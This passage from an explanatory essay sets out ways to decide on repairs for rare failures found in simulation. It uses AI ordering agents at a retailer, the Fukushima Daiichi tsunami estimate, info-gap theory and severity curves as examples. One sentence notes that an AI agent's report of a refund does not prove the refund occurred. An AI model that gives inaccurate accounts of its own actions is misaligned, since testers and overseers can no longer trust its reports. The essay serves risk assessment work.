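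About 90% of that average comes from the top of the range, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Research that could rule out those probabilities is therefore more useful than research into the rest of the range. By the rule of three, ruling them out takes 3,000 years of operation without a failure, which 400 similar customers would accumulate in seven and a half years. Evidence that some step in the failure cannot happen may be quicker to get.

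This rule can recommend too many repairs if the range doesn't allow for the chance that the failure exists only in the simulator. If nine in ten of the failures a search finds are simulator errors, the average expected loss in the example drops from £29,000 to £2,900, and the reviewer is no longer worth the cost. The £150 limit is still worth its cost on average, but no longer at the bottom of the range, where the expected loss is now £20.

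Second, a search pushes severity as high as the simulator allows, and the threshold falls in proportion. If a bug makes the simulator report a loss of £20 billion, even a probability of 1 in 100,000 seems to justify spending £200,000 a year. The retailer should cap the loss used in the calculation at an amount it can check, such as the value of all the goods its suppliers could deliver.

A calculation for a single scenario doesn't show the total cost of acting on many fantastical ones. A thousand small limits at £150 a year each cost £150,000 a year. C should also include the risk that a limit goes wrong, for example by blocking a genuine order on the busiest day of December, and the attention it takes away from more ordinary faults.

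### Acting on one verified failure

Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, argue that a single credible failure with serious consequences can justify a repair even if nobody knows how often it happens. In their example, one verified case of a model giving usable help with building a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access, because it shows that the capability exists.

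The argument is strongest when somebody wants the failure. A person who learns that a model gives such help can ask again, so a low frequency in past use gives little reassurance. Nobody is trying to fill the retailer's warehouses, so an accident such as scenario B happens only as often as its conditions arise. For accidents, the argument is stronger when the repair is cheap. One verified spiral of orders would justify the £150 limit, but the retailer would want some idea of the frequency before replacing the agents at £300,000 a year.

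It also matters what counts as "verified". Palia and colleagues at Microsoft, whose paper draws on practitioners' experience rather than new data, point out that an agent's report of a refund does not prove that the refund happened, so the tester has to check the account afterwards. Scenario B has so far happened only in a simulator. The retailer could replay it in a copy of its real ordering system, disconnected from suppliers, and check whether the orders go through.

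### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

In 2008, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had an estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. How TEPCO handled the estimate is an example of choosing a plausibility threshold with no record of the failure.

When the company ordered the first reactor in 1966, it planned its tsunami defences for a water level of 3.1 metres, based on the waves from a 1960 earthquake in Chile. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company raised the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres in 2002, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The ground around the main buildings was about 10 metres above sea level.

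In July 2002, a government research body judged that a large tsunami earthquake, one that raises unusually high waves for its magnitude, could happen anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan. It put the chance at about 20% in 30 years for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch. No such earthquake was on record off Fukushima.

In 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres if the 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake, which had happened farther north, recurred off Fukushima. Omoto (2016), in *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*, describes this as a hypothetical analysis. A 2006 TEPCO study had estimated the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at 1 in 100,000 a year.

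Officials reported the results to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the division responsible for nuclear sites. In July 2008 he decided to refer the question to the civil engineers' society for study, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). TEPCO did not build defences against the higher wave. It did look for deposits from a great ninth-century tsunami, but reported finding none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture (TEPCO, 2011). A company spokesman later said the figures came from an "extreme simulation" that TEPCO had not needed to reflect in its facilities (*TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters*, 2011). TEPCO briefed the regulator on 7 March 2011.

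Four days later, a tsunami flooded the main building area to a height of 14 to 15 metres, according to TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. The water stood 4 to 5 metres deep around the buildings. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

The investigators mostly criticised how TEPCO had handled its doubt. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that the company and the regulator had wanted further studies and had taken no interim measures (quoted in Business Standard). According to International House of Japan (2026), the Japanese parliament's investigation described a "distortion of risk management" at TEPCO, and a 2014 US National Research Council report identified the lack of a strong safety culture as an important contributing factor.

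The courts disagreed about whether the estimate created a duty to act. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court found the government assessment scientifically reliable and held that an operator must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote. It ordered former executives to pay 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion. The Tokyo High Court overturned this in 2025. As Nuclear Engineering International reports, the court held that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not a sufficient basis for swift construction work. In the criminal case, the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and another executive final in March 2025, calling a tsunami of that size unforeseeable, according to Newsday.

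The judges were deciding whether to hold individuals liable, which takes stronger evidence than a decision to take precautions. Under the cost rule, the evidence for a precaution can be much weaker. The 2006 study implies a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the 6% figure implies about 1 in 500, although not every such earthquake would have flooded the plant. If an accident costs 13 trillion yen, the expected loss is between 130 million and 26 billion yen a year, or very roughly $0.9 million to $180 million. Whether a sea wall passes could depend on which figure is used. Watertight doors and a few emergency batteries on higher ground could have passed even on TEPCO's lower figure. A fixed cutoff of 1 in 10,000, applied to that figure, would have ruled out all three precautions.

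This conclusion looks stronger in hindsight than it should. Even if the annual probability was 1 in 500, a delay from July 2008 to March 2011 would have been harmless about 99.5% of the time. Nobody has counted the alarming estimates that operators set aside and that never came true, so the accident alone is not enough to tell how often acting on such estimates would have been unnecessary.

The estimate was also right partly by luck. It assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8.3, but the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and a different source. According to a summary by JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, the Supreme Court found the calculation reasonable in a separate case about the state's liability. But the court also concluded that a sea wall designed for the estimated wave would probably not have prevented the accident, because the real tsunami was larger and came from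 other directions too. Defences against flooding by any route would have depended less on the scenario being correct.

### Evidence for each link

Another rule is to accept a scenario if every mechanism in it has happened somewhere, even if the whole chain never has. The pathway models in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lay out the steps from an initial hazard to the final harm, so an assessor can look for evidence on each step and for the step that is easiest to block.

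Scenario B needs four things to happen on the same day. Messages have to speed up while demand is high, and agents have to raise their orders in response to one another. Suppliers have to accept the orders immediately, and the orders have to go unchecked by employees for several hours. The retailer may find examples of each in its own records, in a test or at another company.

The objection is that the four links may not occur together. Suppose each happens on 1 day in 10. If they are independent, all four coincide on 1 day in 10,000. If they tend to happen together, they could coincide on as many as 1 day in 10. They might also never coincide, for instance if messages speed up only on sale days and managers watch every order on those days. Separate evidence for each link is consistent with all three cases.

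At Fukushima, most links in the accident's chain of events had precedents. The 1896 earthquake had produced an enormous tsunami, and in 1999 a storm flood had disabled safety equipment at the Blayais nuclear plant in France. The missing evidence was about how the links connected, specifically whether an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen off Fukushima. The civil engineers' society had no model of such an earthquake there because it lacked data on the area's past tsunamis.

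Most of the testing should therefore go to whether neighbouring steps can happen together. The retailer can run its agents at the message speeds it recorded on sale days and see whether they start to raise each other's orders. It can also check who was reading the orders on those days. If two neighbouring steps hold under the same conditions, that is better evidence than seeing each step separately, however often. The conjunction effect is another reason for care, because a chain of familiar steps sounds more probable than it is.

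### Robust satisficing

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap decision theory* for choices where probabilities are unknown. Under its rule, *robust satisficing*, the decision-maker starts with a best estimate and the worst result they would accept. They then work out how wrong the estimate could be before each option fell short of that result, and choose the option that tolerates the largest error.

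For the retailer, let p̃ be the best estimate of the annual probability and *c* the highest acceptable yearly cost, counting both the repair and the expected loss. The robustness of an option *d* is

α(d) = the largest α such that cost(d, p) ≤ c for every p up to α × p̃

Suppose the estimated probability is 1 in 10,000, the highest acceptable expected cost is £40,000 and the reviewer catches nine spirals in ten. Without a reviewer, the expected cost stays acceptable up to a probability of 1 in 500, which is 20 times the estimate. With the reviewer, the retailer pays £20,000 plus a tenth of the expected loss, and the total stays acceptable up to 1 in 100, which is 100 times the estimate. Robust satisficing therefore favours the reviewer. Minimising expected cost at the best estimate favours having no reviewer, because the expected cost is £2,000 without one and £20,200 with one.

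The answer depends on the acceptable cost. Below about £22,000, doing nothing tolerates the larger error. The hard choice is now about a budget rather than a probability, and managers may find a budget easier to defend.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and longtime critic of info-gap theory, argues in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) that the theory explores outward from an estimate that may be wildly wrong, although it is meant for severe uncertainty. He also argues that it is a version of the older maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires a known worst case and his theory does not.

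The first criticism doesn't affect the reviewer example, because only one quantity is uncertain and using the reviewer remains acceptable at a higher probability than doing nothing does, whatever the estimate. It matters when two quantities are uncertain. Suppose the retailer can repair only one of two failures and would accept either at 1 in 100 a year. It estimates the failure like A at 1 in 1,000 and the one like B at 1 in 100,000. Leaving B alone would be acceptable even if its estimate were a thousand times too low, but leaving A alone would be acceptable only up to a tenfold error, so the method recommends repairing A. That recommendation depends on the very low estimate for B, which comes from a correlation that is in doubt because it was measured on ordinary days.

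### Reporting the whole curve

A tester can also report the probability of each level of severity, without setting a threshold, and let the decision-maker weigh the trade-off. In the table, severity is the sum of the retailer's two shocks, *x* + *y*, and the losses are invented.

| Severity | Loss | Bell curve | t-distribution, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £50,000 | 1 day in 79 | 1 day in 59 |
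| 6 | £500,000 | 1 day in 2,500 | 1 day in 220 |
| 8 | £5 million | 1 day in 258,000 | 1 day in 625 |

The two columns are nearly equal for the small loss but differ by a factor of about 400 for the large one. A manager can see that the case for repairing the small loss doesn't depend on the choice of distribution, while any claim about the £5 million loss does. A single threshold or a single column would hide this difference, so the tester should report results for every distribution consistent with the records.

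The curve also partly addresses the Covid-19 Inquiry's complaint about single scenarios, because planners who use it have to consider several sizes of the same event. But it would not have helped if planners had built it only from SARS, and it does not remove the burden Hammond described, since somebody has to prepare for more than one point on the curve.

Its main weakness is that a busy manager can use whichever column supports the cheaper decision. Palia and colleagues propose a written record that names the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty, gives their reasons and lists the changes that would reopen the decision. For the retailer, those changes would include a new model behind any of its agents, a change in who approves large orders and a sale larger than any in its logs.
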